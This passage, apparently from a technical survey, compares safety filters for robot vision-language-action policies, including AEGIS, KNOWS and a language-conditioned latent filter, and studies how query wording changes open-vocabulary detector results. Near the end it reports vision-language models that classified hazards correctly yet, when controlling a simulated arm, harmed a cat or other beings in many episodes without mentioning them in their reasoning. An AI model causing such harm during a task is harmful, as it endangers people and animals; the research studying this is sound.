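| Long | 12.8% → 79.6% | 35.8% → 43.8% | 16.5% → 59.8% | 54.3% → 46.3% |
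| Average | 18.7% → 77.9% | 50.9% → 68.1% | 17.1% → 68.9% | 57.8% → 67.5% |

Collision-free episodes became about four times as common in both settings. Hu and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT, a second policy without a filter, and reported that an average of 5.7% of its episodes were collision-free with full motion. That average is wrong, because its scores on the four suites (8.3%, 19.5%, 11.5% and 6.0%) average 11.3%. The reported averages for $\pi_{0.5}$ and AEGIS match their suite scores.

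Avoiding the obstacle often helped the robot finish its task, because a fallen object can block the target. In one Level I scenario, the policy alone never put the milk in the basket with translation only, but with AEGIS it succeeded in 74% of episodes.

The Long suite is the exception. With full motion, the filter lowered task success from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, such as unusual heights, where the policy behaves erratically and may not recover. Long tasks presumably give this more chances to happen. With translation only, the filter raised success, but mainly because the unfiltered policy did much worse in that setting than with full motion. The filtered policy scored about the same in both.

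Hu and colleagues also ran AEGIS on a real Franka arm with two tasks, each at two levels. They show on video that the unfiltered policy hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they give no counts.

### Why collisions remain

With full motion, the arm still disturbed the obstacle in 31.1% of episodes. Hu and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to misidentified obstacles, poor localisation and point filtering that underestimates the obstacle's size. They add that arm links the filter doesn't protect sometimes collide. Their appendix gives results by task but not the number of failures from each cause.

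The task results show that failures cluster in particular scenarios. In the translation-only tests, eight of the 32 scenarios account for 56% of the collisions, and four scenarios had none. When the robot had to put chocolate pudding in a basket, it avoided the obstacle in every Level II episode but in only 32% of Level I episodes. It still completed the task in 92% of the Level I episodes, so in at least 60% of them it both finished the task and disturbed the obstacle. This pattern suggests that errors recur with particular objects or layouts rather than occurring independently in each episode.

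Later researchers reran AEGIS with different ways of naming the obstacle. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) replaced GLM-4.5V with another vision-language model, Qwen3-VL. *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) and *WBAG* (Zhen, Jo and colleagues, 2026) used correct labels from the simulator.

| Test of AEGIS | Source of the obstacle's name | What counted as a collision | Episodes with a collision |
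|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | GLM-4.5V | Obstacle moved over 1 mm | 31.1% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan | Qwen3-VL | Obstacle moved over 1 mm | 30.8% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Correct label | Physical contact, or obstacle moved without recorded contact | 27.0% |
| Zhen and colleagues | Correct label | Any non-task object moved over 1 cm | 29.1% |

The tests count collisions differently, so small differences between their results mean little. But supplying the right name did not remove most of the collisions, so misidentification, the first cause that Hu and colleagues list, is probably a minor one on this benchmark. It could matter much more in a room where the vision-language model has no list of likely names.

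A better detector helped only slightly. When Zhen and colleagues replaced Grounding DINO with SAM 3 and kept the correct name, the share of episodes in which no non-task object moved rose from 70.9% to 72.9%.

Agarwal and Raghunathan measured how much the obstacle's estimated geometry and the unprotected links contribute. The new filter keeps the AEGIS pipeline but guards the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids instead of one. The elbow and upper arm remain unguarded. On the static benchmark, Agarwal and Raghunathan compared geometry estimated from camera images with exact geometry from the simulator, and found these collision rates:

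| Guarded parts | Geometry from images | Exact geometry |
|---|---|---|
| End effector only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

Replacing perceived geometry with exact geometry lowers the collision rate by 9 to 11 percentage points, and protecting more of the arm lowers it by 6 to 8. Imperfect perception therefore accounts for about a third of the collisions that occur when only the end-effector is protected. With both improvements, the robot still disturbs the obstacle in one episode in seven.

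Some of the rest may come from cases where no command satisfies all the filter's constraints. In those cases, Agarwal and Raghunathan's implementation executes the policy's original action, so the filter gives the robot no protection.

The load in the gripper matters too, because a filter can keep every part of the arm away from the wine bottle and still let a carried milk carton hit it. AEGIS represents the load with a hand-made ellipsoid, which is longer when the robot is to carry something tall, such as the carton. Zhen et al. and Wilkinson et al. built filters that cover the whole arm and add the shape of the held object after the grasp. Without that addition, the share of safe episodes drops from 97.4% to 77.5% for Zhen et al.'s filter and from 91.2% to 76.7% for Wilkinson et al.'s.

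The loose ellipsoids in AEGIS may provide some accidental protection. Zhen and colleagues tested two filters that guarded only the end effector and its load against all the obstacles. With loose ellipsoids, 82.8% of episodes were safe, compared with 68.4% for shapes that followed the objects closely. This is probably because a bulky ellipsoid around the gripper also keeps the unguarded wrist away from obstacles.

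### One obstacle out of several

AEGIS guards only one object per task, and SafeLIBERO checks only one for collisions. An arm that avoided the wine bottle but swept a mug off the table would count as collision-free. Zhen and colleagues therefore checked every object that the task didn't require the robot to touch. In one of their AEGIS runs, the arm picked up an object unrelated to the task, which the filter allowed because that object was not the named obstacle.

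They then extended the protection to the whole scene by giving SAM 3 a fixed list of ten phrases, including "bottle", "bowl", "black notebook" and "blue moka pot". They kept the single ellipsoid on the gripper. Safe episodes rose from 72.9% to 82.8%, but the share in which the robot also completed its task fell from 55.6% to 46.3%.

The average combines opposite effects. Covering everything raised the share of safe episodes from 65.3% to 90.0% in the Object suite but lowered it from 86.3% to 77.3% in the Goal suite, where safe completions also fell from 76.8% to 52.3%. Zhen and colleagues don't explain the Goal result. More obstacles may force the arm into detours that bring its unguarded links close to other objects.

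Their full system, which used close-fitting shapes for the whole arm and its load, was safe in 97.4% of episodes and completed the task safely in 59.4%. It avoided most of the loss in task success, although completions in the Goal suite were still lower than with one guarded obstacle. The system got the identities of the target, goal and supports from the simulator, so these results don't include mistakes about what the robot may touch.

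A fixed list also has the same problem with unlisted objects that VLMaps had. SAM 3 finds only what the ten phrases describe, and these phrases suit the benchmark's objects. Detecting a candle or a pair of glasses would require another phrase.

### Following an obstacle that moves

AEGIS fits its ellipsoid once and does not move it, so if someone slides the bottle 30 cm along the table, the filter keeps protecting the empty spot. Agarwal and Raghunathan update the position with optical flow, which tracks small patches of the image from one frame to the next. Every five control steps, the software measures how far the patches on the obstacle have moved and shifts the ellipsoid's centre by the same amount. The ellipsoid's size and orientation stay fixed, and the method relies on the obstacle staying at the same height. It would follow a bottle sliding along the table, but not one that someone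 lifts or tips over.

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested the new filter under six conditions, in which the obstacle stood still, circled, moved back and forth, or moved away by one of three distances. The moving obstacles travelled at 5 cm/s. Averaged over the six conditions, the policy alone disturbed the obstacle in 65.6% of episodes, compared with 35.7% with AEGIS and 27.3% with the new filter. The rate of safe completion was 29.4% without a filter, 44.9% with AEGIS and 50.4% with the new filter, but the difference between the two filters was not statistically significant.

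These rates include very light disturbances. With the new filter, the simulator recorded contact between the robot and the obstacle in 48% of the episodes flagged as collisions, compared with 82% for the policy alone.

Running the detector again during the task to follow a moving object hardly helped. When the obstacle moved away by 30 cm, the arm disturbed it in 30.3% of episodes with a frozen ellipsoid, 30.1% with repeated detection and 22.4% with optical flow. The software accepted a new detection only if it lay within 5 cm of the last accepted position, to avoid jumping to another object. After a larger movement, this rule rejected correct detections, so the software kept the old, wrong position. It accepted at least one update in only 184 of 624 episodes.

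When the obstacle stood still, repeated detection raised collisions by 8.8 percentage points compared with fitting the ellipsoid once, because each new detection changed its shape slightly.

Agarwal and Raghunathan tested how accurate the position has to be by deliberately shifting the ellipsoid and measuring how much of the reduction in collisions remained. After a 2.5 cm shift, 92% of the reduction remained, and after a 5 cm shift, 73% did. The typical error in the fitted centre was 2.1 cm, so the filter tolerates ordinary localisation errors fairly well. But a box around the wrong object is usually off by much more than 5 cm.

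An average can hide such mistakes. In the 30 cm test, the collision rate was 22.4% whether the detector received a hand-corrected phrase or the one Qwen3-VL produced. In six of the 624 episodes, though, the same plausible, incorrect phrase made the filter guard the wrong object. That is about 1% of episodes, but a user who owned the misdescribed object might get the error every time.

In tests on a small physical arm, a person moved a bottle or a box across the robot's path. The arm touched the object in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without. The robot completed its task 11 times with the filter and 13 times without. The filter may have lowered the completion rate, but 16 episodes are too few to tell.

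### Picking up the wrong bowl

A collision filter leaves the choice of target to the policy. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested eight VLA policies on a broader set of dangers than SafeLIBERO covers. Their benchmark has 75 tasks in five groups: grasping objects by a safe part, working with people, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a human hand that holds something, and refusing unsafe instructions. Each group has three levels of difficulty. Cui and colleagues trained the policies on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. Any safety violation ended the episode and counted as a failure.

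The training produced fairly careful policies. In the hardest version of the hand-avoidance tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ trained on 500 demonstrations per task and run without any filter collided in 10.0% of episodes, completed 51.3%, and failed the other 38.7% without a collision. When trained on 50 demonstrations per task, it collided in 12.7% and completed 48.9%. A conventional planner with access to the simulator's exact state completed 87% without any collisions, so most of the failed tasks were physically possible.

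Cui and colleagues describe two common types of failure without a collision. Some policies halted, wavered or moved the arm into a position it couldn't continue from. Others grasped the wrong object, especially where several looked alike. In one example, the target was the black bowl next to the cookie box, but the policy made a stable, collision-free grasp on something else. Cui and colleagues say this happens often but give no rate, and the 38.7% doesn't separate wrong-object grasps from the other failures.

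Two other models, built for reasoning about robot tasks, were tested on whether they refuse unsafe instructions. One refused 80% of openly malicious instructions but only 20% of deceptive ones. The other refused 56% of the malicious instructions and 36% of the deceptive ones.

AEGIS could not detect a wrong grasp. As long as the bowl in the gripper isn't the named obstacle, $h$ stays positive and the filter doesn't intervene. If the policy reaches for the obstacle, the filter holds the gripper back and the task stalls. Wilkinson and colleagues saw this with their own filter when a policy pushed off its path tried to pick up an object the filter kept it from touching.

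In AEGIS, the policy locates the target with its own vision, while the vision-language model and Grounding DINO locate the obstacle, and no step checks that the results are consistent. Suppose a user asks for the white mug and the vision-language model names the striped mug beside it as the obstacle. If Grounding DINO boxes the white mug by mistake, the filter keeps the robot away from the mug it was asked to pick up. If the policy also mistakes the striped mug for the white one, the filter lets the robot pick up the striped mug.

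## Finding the hazard without a separate text-queried detector

In AEGIS, the policy locates the object to pick up and Grounding DINO locates the obstacle, so the two can differ on which mug is the target and which is the obstacle. KNOWS, a filter from Park and colleagues, reads the target from the policy itself and treats every other object as an obstacle. It therefore doesn't need a vision-language model to name the hazard or a text query to find it.

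KNOWS still needs the locations of the objects. It gets them from YOLOE, a fast segmentation model that Park and colleagues fine-tuned to outline the movable objects in the scene. The policy's attention determines only which of these objects the robot may touch.

### From attention to a constraint

The policy $\pi_{0.5}$ divides each camera image into 256 patches. While it computes its next actions, many small units called attention heads each give every patch a weight, which sets how much that patch influences the result. For one head, the weights are

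$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{act}} K_{\text{vis}}^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $Q_{\text{act}}$ comes from the actions, $K_{\text{vis}}$ from the patches, and $d$ is the length of the vectors. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1.

Park and colleagues recorded every attention head during four episodes and looked for heads that put the most weight on the object the arm was approaching, or on the destination once the arm was carrying something. They used the best one in all their tests.

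KNOWS projects each object's ellipsoid onto the image and adds up the weight on the patches it covers. It sums this weight $m_{i,t}$ over recent frames and divides by the object's visible area $\alpha_{i,t}$, summed over the same frames:

$$d_i = \frac{\sum_t m_{i,t}}{\sum_t \alpha_{i,t}}.$$

Suppose a mug receives a total weight of 0.3 over 600 pixels and a milk carton receives 0.4 over 2,000 pixels. The mug's density is 0.0005 and the carton's is 0.0002, so the mug is the target even though the carton received more weight.

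If no object is clearly ahead of the others, KNOWS exempts nothing, so the filter keeps the gripper away from everything, including the object it is supposed to grasp.

Every non-exempt object gets a margin like the one in AEGIS, and the filter applies a discrete-time CBF condition to each one. YOLOE's masks update the centre of each ellipsoid at every step. If no command satisfies all the constraints, the robot stops.

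### Speed and collisions

In Park and colleagues' system, reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, because the policy has already done most of the computation. Segmentation, depth processing, target selection and filtering take another 49 milliseconds, so the total just fits within a 50-millisecond control step. Agarwal and Raghunathan measured 458 milliseconds for Grounding DINO on two views and 1,146 milliseconds for the model that names the hazard, but they used a laptop chip, while Park and colleagues used a workstation with two large graphics cards.

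Park and colleagues tested KNOWS on SafeLIBERO and added a level in which the obstacle moves for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared KNOWS with a filter that places one fixed ellipsoid around the obstacle at the start, as AEGIS does, but takes the obstacle's outline from the simulator. The table averages their results over the four suites.

| Obstacle | Measure | No filter | Fixed ellipsoid | KNOWS |
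|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still, near the target | Collision | 87.6% | 17.8% | 23.6% |
| | Completed safely | 11.5% | 63.1% | 59.9% |
| Still, in the arm's path | Collision | 77.0% | 23.9% | 31.3% |
| | Completed safely | 20.0% | 55.6% | 53.8% |
| Moving | Collision | 76.3% | 70.8% | 26.9% |
| | Completed safely | 21.4% | 25.5% | 55.8% |

With stationary obstacles, KNOWS does slightly worse than a filter that never misidentifies the obstacle. A real detector makes mistakes, so KNOWS might match or beat one, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

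Only KNOWS updates obstacle positions during the run, so its large gain with moving obstacles doesn't show that attention is better than a detector. The optical-flow results of Agarwal and Raghunathan suggest that a filter that identified the obstacle once and then tracked it might have provided much of the same protection.

### When attention and the arm disagree

KNOWS removes errors caused by a vision-language model naming the wrong obstacle. But its filter still leaves out any object that YOLOE fails to outline, just as AEGIS leaves out any object it fails to detect. KNOWS also introduces a new error. If the wrong object is identified as the target, the filter exempts that object and doesn't protect it.

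Park and colleagues don't report how often the head picks the right object, but they found that attention on the correct target early in an episode predicts success. In 80 episodes of long tasks, a randomly chosen successful episode had a higher attention density on the target than a randomly chosen failed one 89% of the time. They propose using this density as a confidence signal. The correlation also means that the filter's information about the target tends to be worst when the policy is already failing.

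Other measurements of the same policy give more reason for caution. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that the peak of $\pi_{0.5}$'s attention landed on the target about 63% of the time, compared with 96% for OpenVLA, an older policy. The study did not use the attention head that Park and colleagues selected, and that head may do better.

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) swapped the requested object with another on the table. Attention from the object's name followed the object to its new place, but the gripper closed on it in only 42 of 200 episodes. The gripper usually went to where the object had been during training.

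They then blocked the direct route from the instruction to the actions, so the instruction could affect the actions only through the image. By a stricter count, the number of correct reaches rose from 29 to 64, while the actions' attention to the object hardly changed. So where the arm reaches can change without much change in attention.

Suppose someone has swapped the juice and the milk, and the arm heads for the milk when asked for the juice. If the attention is on the juice, KNOWS keeps the arm away from the milk and the task stalls. If the attention is on the milk, the robot picks it up.

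### A filter that takes the rule as input

KNOWS avoids every object except the target and has no input for a user's rule, so a user can't tell it to keep water away from a laptop or to ignore a cardboard box. Adding the rule to the policy's own instruction may not help. In an example from *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), $\pi_{0.5}$ was told not to hit or grasp any object, but it tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a box on the way.

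Tabbara and colleagues instead train a separate filter that takes the rule as text. It builds on latent safety filters, which apply Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to a neural network's internal representation of the scene rather than to a floor plan. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy trained a classifier to mark failures in such a representation (*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, 2025), but the kind of failure was set during training. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify a new constraint at run time with an image.

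The new filter gives the camera images, the arm's state and a rule such as "avoid the milk box" to the vision-language part of $\pi_{0.5}$. The filter averages the resulting 968 vectors into one vector $z$ of 2,048 numbers. A second network, the critic, uses $z$ and a proposed action $a$ to estimate $Q(z,a)$, which is roughly the smallest safety margin the robot will have if it takes that action and then acts as safely as it can.

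During training, the critic learns to match the target

$$y = (1-\gamma)\,h + \gamma\,\min\big\{h,\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\big\},$$

where $h$ is the current margin, $z'$ is the representation after the action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor close to 1. Suppose the arm is 10 cm outside the forbidden distance, but the best it can do after this action is to end up 1 cm inside. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the target is $0.01 \times 0.10 + 0.99 \times (-0.01)$, or about $-0.009$. The critic learns to reject the action while the arm is still 10 cm clear.

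At run time, the filter executes the policy's action if $Q$ is high enough. Otherwise it samples up to 200 alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. This search takes about 220 milliseconds, which is too slow for the 50-millisecond control step. Executing a learned safe action directly takes 43 milliseconds but completes fewer tasks in some tests.

### Who labels the failures

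In these experiments, the margin $h$ came from the simulator, which provides the exact distance between the arm and each named object. A real kitchen has no such record, so Tabbara and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model could supply the labels by judging, from an image and the text of the rule, whether the scene shows a violation.

In one test, 11 models classified 250 images with a violation and 250 without. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, correctly labeled 95.2% of the safe images but caught only 56.4% of the violations. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6%, but it also marked 64.4% of the safe images as violations. Two models labeled every image safe. Even with ten consecutive frames, the best model caught only 37.6% of the violations.

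Tabbara and colleagues therefore did not use a judge for training. Any violation the judge missed would have become an example of safe behaviour. A detector that misses a bottle in one frame may find it in the next, but a critic trained on consistently wrong labels would repeat the error in similar scenes.

### Results on familiar and new objects

The filter was tested in simulation with simple controllers that ignored the rule. In two tasks, the robot had to avoid one or two named objects while moving a block or wiping a table. In the others, it had to stack coloured blocks in a given order, with rules such as "grasp the red cube".

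| Task | Measure | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a block | Hit a named object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| | Task completed | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wipe a table | Hit a named object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| | Dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stack three blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| | Stack completed | 0% | 48% | 52% |
| Stack four blocks | Grasped in the right order | 0% | 94% | 64% |
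| | Stack completed | 0% | 14% | 0% |

In the block-moving task, the robot collided just as often when the filter received exact positions as when it received images. The learned controller fails even with exact positions, so better perception alone would not have solved the problem. Perception clearly affected the results in the wiping task.

Tabbara and colleagues tested whether the filter used the object name in the rule. They put two objects in the scene, named only one in the rule, and drove the arm toward each in turn. A filter that used the name would block contact with the named object and allow contact with the other.

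| Task and objects | Touched the named object | Touched the unnamed object |
|---|---|---|
| Move a block, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
| Move a block, new objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wipe a table, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wipe a table, new objects | 56% | 70% |

In the block-moving task, the name in the rule made a difference of 48 percentage points with familiar objects, but only 8 with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box, none of which had appeared in the filter's training. The filter still intervened, but the rule's wording had little effect on which object it protected.

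New colours caused less trouble. With three blocks, the order was correct in 82% of runs, about the same as with familiar colours. When Tabbara and colleagues replaced two cubes with cylinders but kept the word "cube" in the rule, the filter still led the robot to the right colour in 64% of runs. The user may want this, or may have meant a cube that is no longer there, but the filter doesn't report the mismatch between the rule and the object.

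All of these rules named something to avoid or grasp, so the tests don't show whether the filter could follow a new kind of rule, such as "don't tilt the cup".

### What someone can check

A text-queried detector produces an outline that the user can check. If the user says "rug" and the outline surrounds the doormat, the user can correct it before the robot moves. An engineer can also check KNOWS by recording which object it exempted at each step and displaying the attention on the image. This record shows which object lost its protection, but not necessarily where the arm is going.

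The language-conditioned filter does not outline or list objects. The link between "milk box" and the carton is somewhere in an average of 968 vectors, and the critic returns a single number. A high number may mean that the carton is far away, or that the filter has linked the words to something else. To tell these apart, an engineer would have to change the rule or move the carton and see whether the number changes. This is practical in a laboratory, but an owner at home would probably discover a wrong link only when the robot hit something.

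A learned representation could also cover failures that an outline can't describe. For example, an arm can knock over a bottle by pushing a box into it, and a filter that only keeps the arm away from the bottle wouldn't prevent this. A critic could learn to predict the fall from examples, but Tabbara and colleagues trained theirs only on distances, so it doesn't yet have this advantage.

### Policies with no explicit rule

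A policy might also avoid hazards without a filter or a stated rule, if training had taught it which requests are dangerous. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of tasks that require nearly the same movement, such as placing a power bank on a tray and placing it on a stove.

On a real Franka arm, they fine-tuned the policy $\pi_0$ only on safe tasks and ran 100 trials per instruction. They then repeated the test after adding an equal number of refusal examples, in which the arm approaches the work area but returns to its starting position without completing the dangerous step. They used stand-ins for the hazards, such as a soft mannequin for the baby and an unplugged power strip.

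| Hazardous task | Safe version completed, safe training only | Hazard completed, safe training only | Safe version completed, with refusals | Hazard completed, with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand a dangerous object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 83% | 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 33% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette unsafely | 37% | 33% | 55% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 31% | 1% |
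| Throw away valuables | 42% | 41% | 35% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 47.4% | 0.4% |

Without refusal examples, the policy completed the hazardous tasks almost as often as the safe ones. This shows that learning a movement from safe demonstrations doesn't teach the policy when not to perform it. The policy may still have had information about the danger, since nothing in its training had taught it to stop.

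The fall to 0.4%, or two completions in 500 trials, shows that refusal training can suppress these hazards without making the robot generally passive. It is much weaker evidence that the policy recognises danger. Each pair differs in its instructions as well as its objects, so the policy could learn to stop at phrases like "into the outlet" without recognising the electrical hazard. The refusal examples also came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests, and Chen and colleagues report no test on a hazard category left out of training.

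In simulation, the remaining failures mostly involved pairs whose safe and hazardous versions looked and sounded alike. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training can teach surface patterns. Refusal also has to work partway through a task, when returning to the start may not be enough. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) describes policies that respond to a stop by dropping the bottle they are holding.

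Chen and colleagues also tried a vision-language model as a judge that could block the policy's actions. Given the image and the instruction, Qwen3-VL-32B caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the property hazards, such as throwing away valuables. Across all categories, it caught 92% of hazards from the instruction alone and 24% from the image alone, so it relied mostly on the words. Unlike the latent critic, this judge records a short reason for each decision, so a reviewer can see that it classified throwing away valuables as harmless.

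In a harder test, the instruction is harmless and the danger is only in the scene. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used requests such as "close the microwave" while a cat is in the door's path. $\pi_{0.5}$ never refused, and it caused harm in 28.1% of episodes, rising to 50.3% after further training on hazard-free demonstrations had made it more capable. Chang and colleagues did not test a policy trained on refusals, so we don't know how much of the improvement in HazardArena would carry over.

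They also tested 12 vision-language models that controlled the arm through commands such as "pick" and "place". GPT-6 Astra classified 89% of the hazardous instructions as risky when asked directly, but it caused harm in 39% of episodes when it controlled the robot. In about half of the harmful episodes across all 12 models, the model's written reasoning mentioned neither the victim nor the hazard. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced harm from 37.4% to 30.4%.

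## How the wording of a query changes what a detector finds

Systems that use a text-queried detector depend on the exact wording of the query, which the user often doesn't choose. In Feng and colleagues' system, GPT-4o reduces a spoken rule to a noun, and in AEGIS a vision-language model names the obstacle. The rule "Keep 1.5 m from people" could reach the detector as "person", "people" or "pedestrian", alone or in a list with the objects from other rules.

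Kim and colleagues measured how much wording matters by running four detectors on the same forest pictures with different queries. Neither this test nor the related ones on exclusions and absent objects involved a robot following a safety rule, so the effects on such rules are inferred.

### The forest-search test

The test imitates a search in which a small drone flies under the trees to look for a missing hiker. An operator might query "person" alone, or add belongings the hiker may have dropped. The test set has 14,980 pictures showing 20,895 people and 5,723 belongings, such as a jacket lying on the ground. A jacket that someone is wearing counts as part of the person.

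Grounding DINO, GLIP and OmDet-Turbo are fusion-based detectors, and OWLv2 is alignment-based. Kim and colleagues gave each detector seven queries: "person" alone, "person" with one of "clothes", "hat", "shoes", "gloves" or "bag", and all six names together. They then adapted the detectors by training a small set of added weights on forest pictures, and repeated the test. The training query always listed all six names in the same order.

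### What average precision measures

Their main measure is average precision (AP). To calculate it for "person", software ranks all the boxes a detector returned for that word by their scores. Precision at any point in the ranking is the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. For $N$ real people, a simplified version of the formula is

$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i,$$

where $P_i$ is the precision when the ranking reaches person $i$, or 0 if the detector never found that person.

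Suppose a detector returns four boxes for a scene with three people, one around each person and one around a tree stump. If the stump ranks second, the precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, and AP is 0.81. If the stump ranks first, they are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and AP drops to 0.64, although the detector found the same three people. Kim and colleagues average the result over ten standards for how closely a box must fit, so loose boxes also lower AP. They report it on a scale of 0 to 100.

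A robot compares each detection's score with a fixed threshold, while average precision (AP) depends only on how the scores rank boxes across thousands of pictures. AP therefore doesn't show which detections would pass the threshold. Halving every score would leave AP unchanged, but the scores for many people could fall below the threshold, and those people would disappear from the robot's map.

### Adding other names to the query

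Adding names to the query changed the AP for "person" in all three fusion-based detectors. Before adaptation, Grounding DINO scored 56.5 with "person" alone, 58.7 when the query also named "clothes" and 55.2 when it named "bag". GLIP scored 48.6 with "person" alone and at least 55.8 when any other name was added. OmDet-Turbo scored between 51.4 and 54.3. OWLv2 scored 58.0 with every query.

Detection of the belongings was much more sensitive to the other names in the query. Grounding DINO's AP for "shoes" was 22.8 when it searched for shoes alone, 13.1 with "person" added and 6.8 with all six names. OmDet-Turbo's AP for "clothes" rose from 23.0 alone to 33.6 with all six names. If a user tells a robot to keep off the shoes in the hallway and then adds four more rules, a fusion-based detector may get worse at finding the shoes.

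AP can hide changes for individual people, because one person found and another lost may cancel out. Kim and colleagues therefore compared the people each detector found with "person" alone, $D(q_0)$, with those it found under a longer query, $D(q)$:

$$\text{lost} = \frac{|D(q_0)\setminus D(q)|}{|D(q_0)|}, \qquad \text{recovered} = \frac{|D(q)\setminus D(q_0)|}{N - |D(q_0)|}.$$

They also counted reassigned people, those the detector no longer reported as a person but still covered with a box for a belonging.

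On average, the unadapted fusion-based detectors lost 0.4% to 0.8% of the people they had found, and recovered 13% to 55% of those they had missed. The recovery rates look far better, but they are shares of a much smaller group. The counts below convert the published rates into people, averaged over the six longer queries:

| Detector, before adaptation | Missed with "person" alone | Lost | Recovered | Reassigned |
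|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 418 | 84 | 56 | 4 |
| GLIP | 464 | 74 | 257 | 16 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 602 | 166 | 126 | 47 |

Only GLIP clearly gained from the extra names. The other two detectors lost more people than they recovered, and after adaptation their gains and losses were nearly equal. Adapted GLIP recovered about 370 people and lost 4, probably because it had been trained only with the full list and did poorly with a single-word query.

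If a robot must keep 1.5 m from people, detecting a person it previously missed doesn't make up for losing another. The robot may come too close to the lost person, who would have been on its map if the user hadn't added a rule about bags. A person reassigned to "bag" is still on the map, but if the only rule for bags is "don't drive over them", the robot may pass right beside the person.

### Realistic confidence thresholds

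These counts include every box, however low its score, up to 100 per picture, so a person counted as lost only if they disappeared from the detector's output. A robot discards low-scoring boxes, so a person can also disappear from its map when a longer query lowers their score slightly. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with confidence thresholds. The table shows the share of detected people who were lost, both on average over the six longer queries and for the worst of those queries.

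| Detector | Threshold 0.25, before adaptation | Threshold 0.5, before adaptation | Threshold 0.5, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 1.4%, worst 2.3% | 3.3%, worst 4.7% | 1.1%, worst 2.3% |
| GLIP | 0.9%, worst 1.5% | 2.5%, worst 3.7% | 0.5%, worst 0.8% |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3.1%, worst 6.8% | 11.4%, worst 36.0% | 1.7%, worst 2.3% |

One change to the list of names caused OmDet-Turbo, at a threshold of 0.5, to miss more than a third of the people it had previously detected. A robot would get no warning of this, because neither the images nor the rule about people had changed.

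Before adaptation, OWLv2 detected none of the 20,895 people at a threshold of 0.5 under any of the queries, so changing the wording could not cause it to lose any. It still had the best AP of the four detectors for "person" alone. A designer who chose it for its AP and apparent stability, and kept a threshold of 0.5 from another detector, would have built a robot that detected none of the people in these pictures.

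### A jacket that counts as a person

Extra names can also reduce false alarms. Kim and colleagues ran the detectors on 4,400 pictures without people and counted the boxes labelled "person" that scored at least 0.25.

| Detector | "Person" alone, before adaptation | All six names, before adaptation | "Person" alone, after adaptation | All six names, after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 3,977 | 1,467 | 5,172 | 301 |
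| GLIP | 89,942 | 91,457 | 27,913 | 3,172 |
| OmDet-Turbo | 3,686 | 2,642 | 3,790 | 1,375 |
| OWLv2 | 0 | 0 | 216 | 216 |

When the query was only "person", 74% of unadapted Grounding DINO's false alarms were on belongings. This is probably because a jacket resembles a person more than it resembles bare ground. Adding "clothes" to the query would then give the detector a better label for the jacket. Kim and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis, and it can't account for the whole drop in false alarms. Adapted GLIP's fell by about 25,000, and only about 4,000 of the ones that disappeared were on belongings.

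If a robot must keep 1.5 m from people and its detector mistakes a coat on a chair for a person, the robot can't enter a circle of about 7 m² around the chair. In the middle of a corridor 3 m wide, that mistake blocks the whole width. Adding "coat" to the query might reopen the corridor, but with a fusion-based detector it might also remove a real person from the map.

A cautious designer could run "person" as a separate query and keep every box it returns, whatever the longer list finds. Adding rules then couldn't remove anyone from the map, but the separate query would bring its own false alarms and take extra computing time.

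### "Hiker", "missing person" and "body"

Renaming the target made a bigger difference than adding other names. Kim and colleagues kept the six-name query but replaced "person" with another word, and still scored the boxes against every person in the pictures. Each cell shows AP before and after adaptation.

| Name in the query | Grounding DINO | GLIP | OmDet-Turbo | OWLv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
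| person | 57.8 → 64.3 | 56.8 → 67.9 | 54.3 → 55.3 | 58.0 → 59.0 |
| people | 59.0 → 63.4 | 57.2 → 67.6 | 53.0 → 55.3 | 56.8 → 58.4 |
| hiker | 58.6 → 62.0 | 22.2 → 20.7 | 52.6 → 52.3 | 56.5 → 44.7 |
| missing person | 53.7 → 39.3 | 56.0 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 56.4 | 55.7 → 57.6 |
| victim | 58.9 → 54.4 | 49.8 → 46.2 | 47.1 → 54.3 | 54.5 → 55.4 |
| body | 54.5 → 42.1 | 51.9 → 57.2 | 20.1 → 32.2 | 54.9 → 40.0 |

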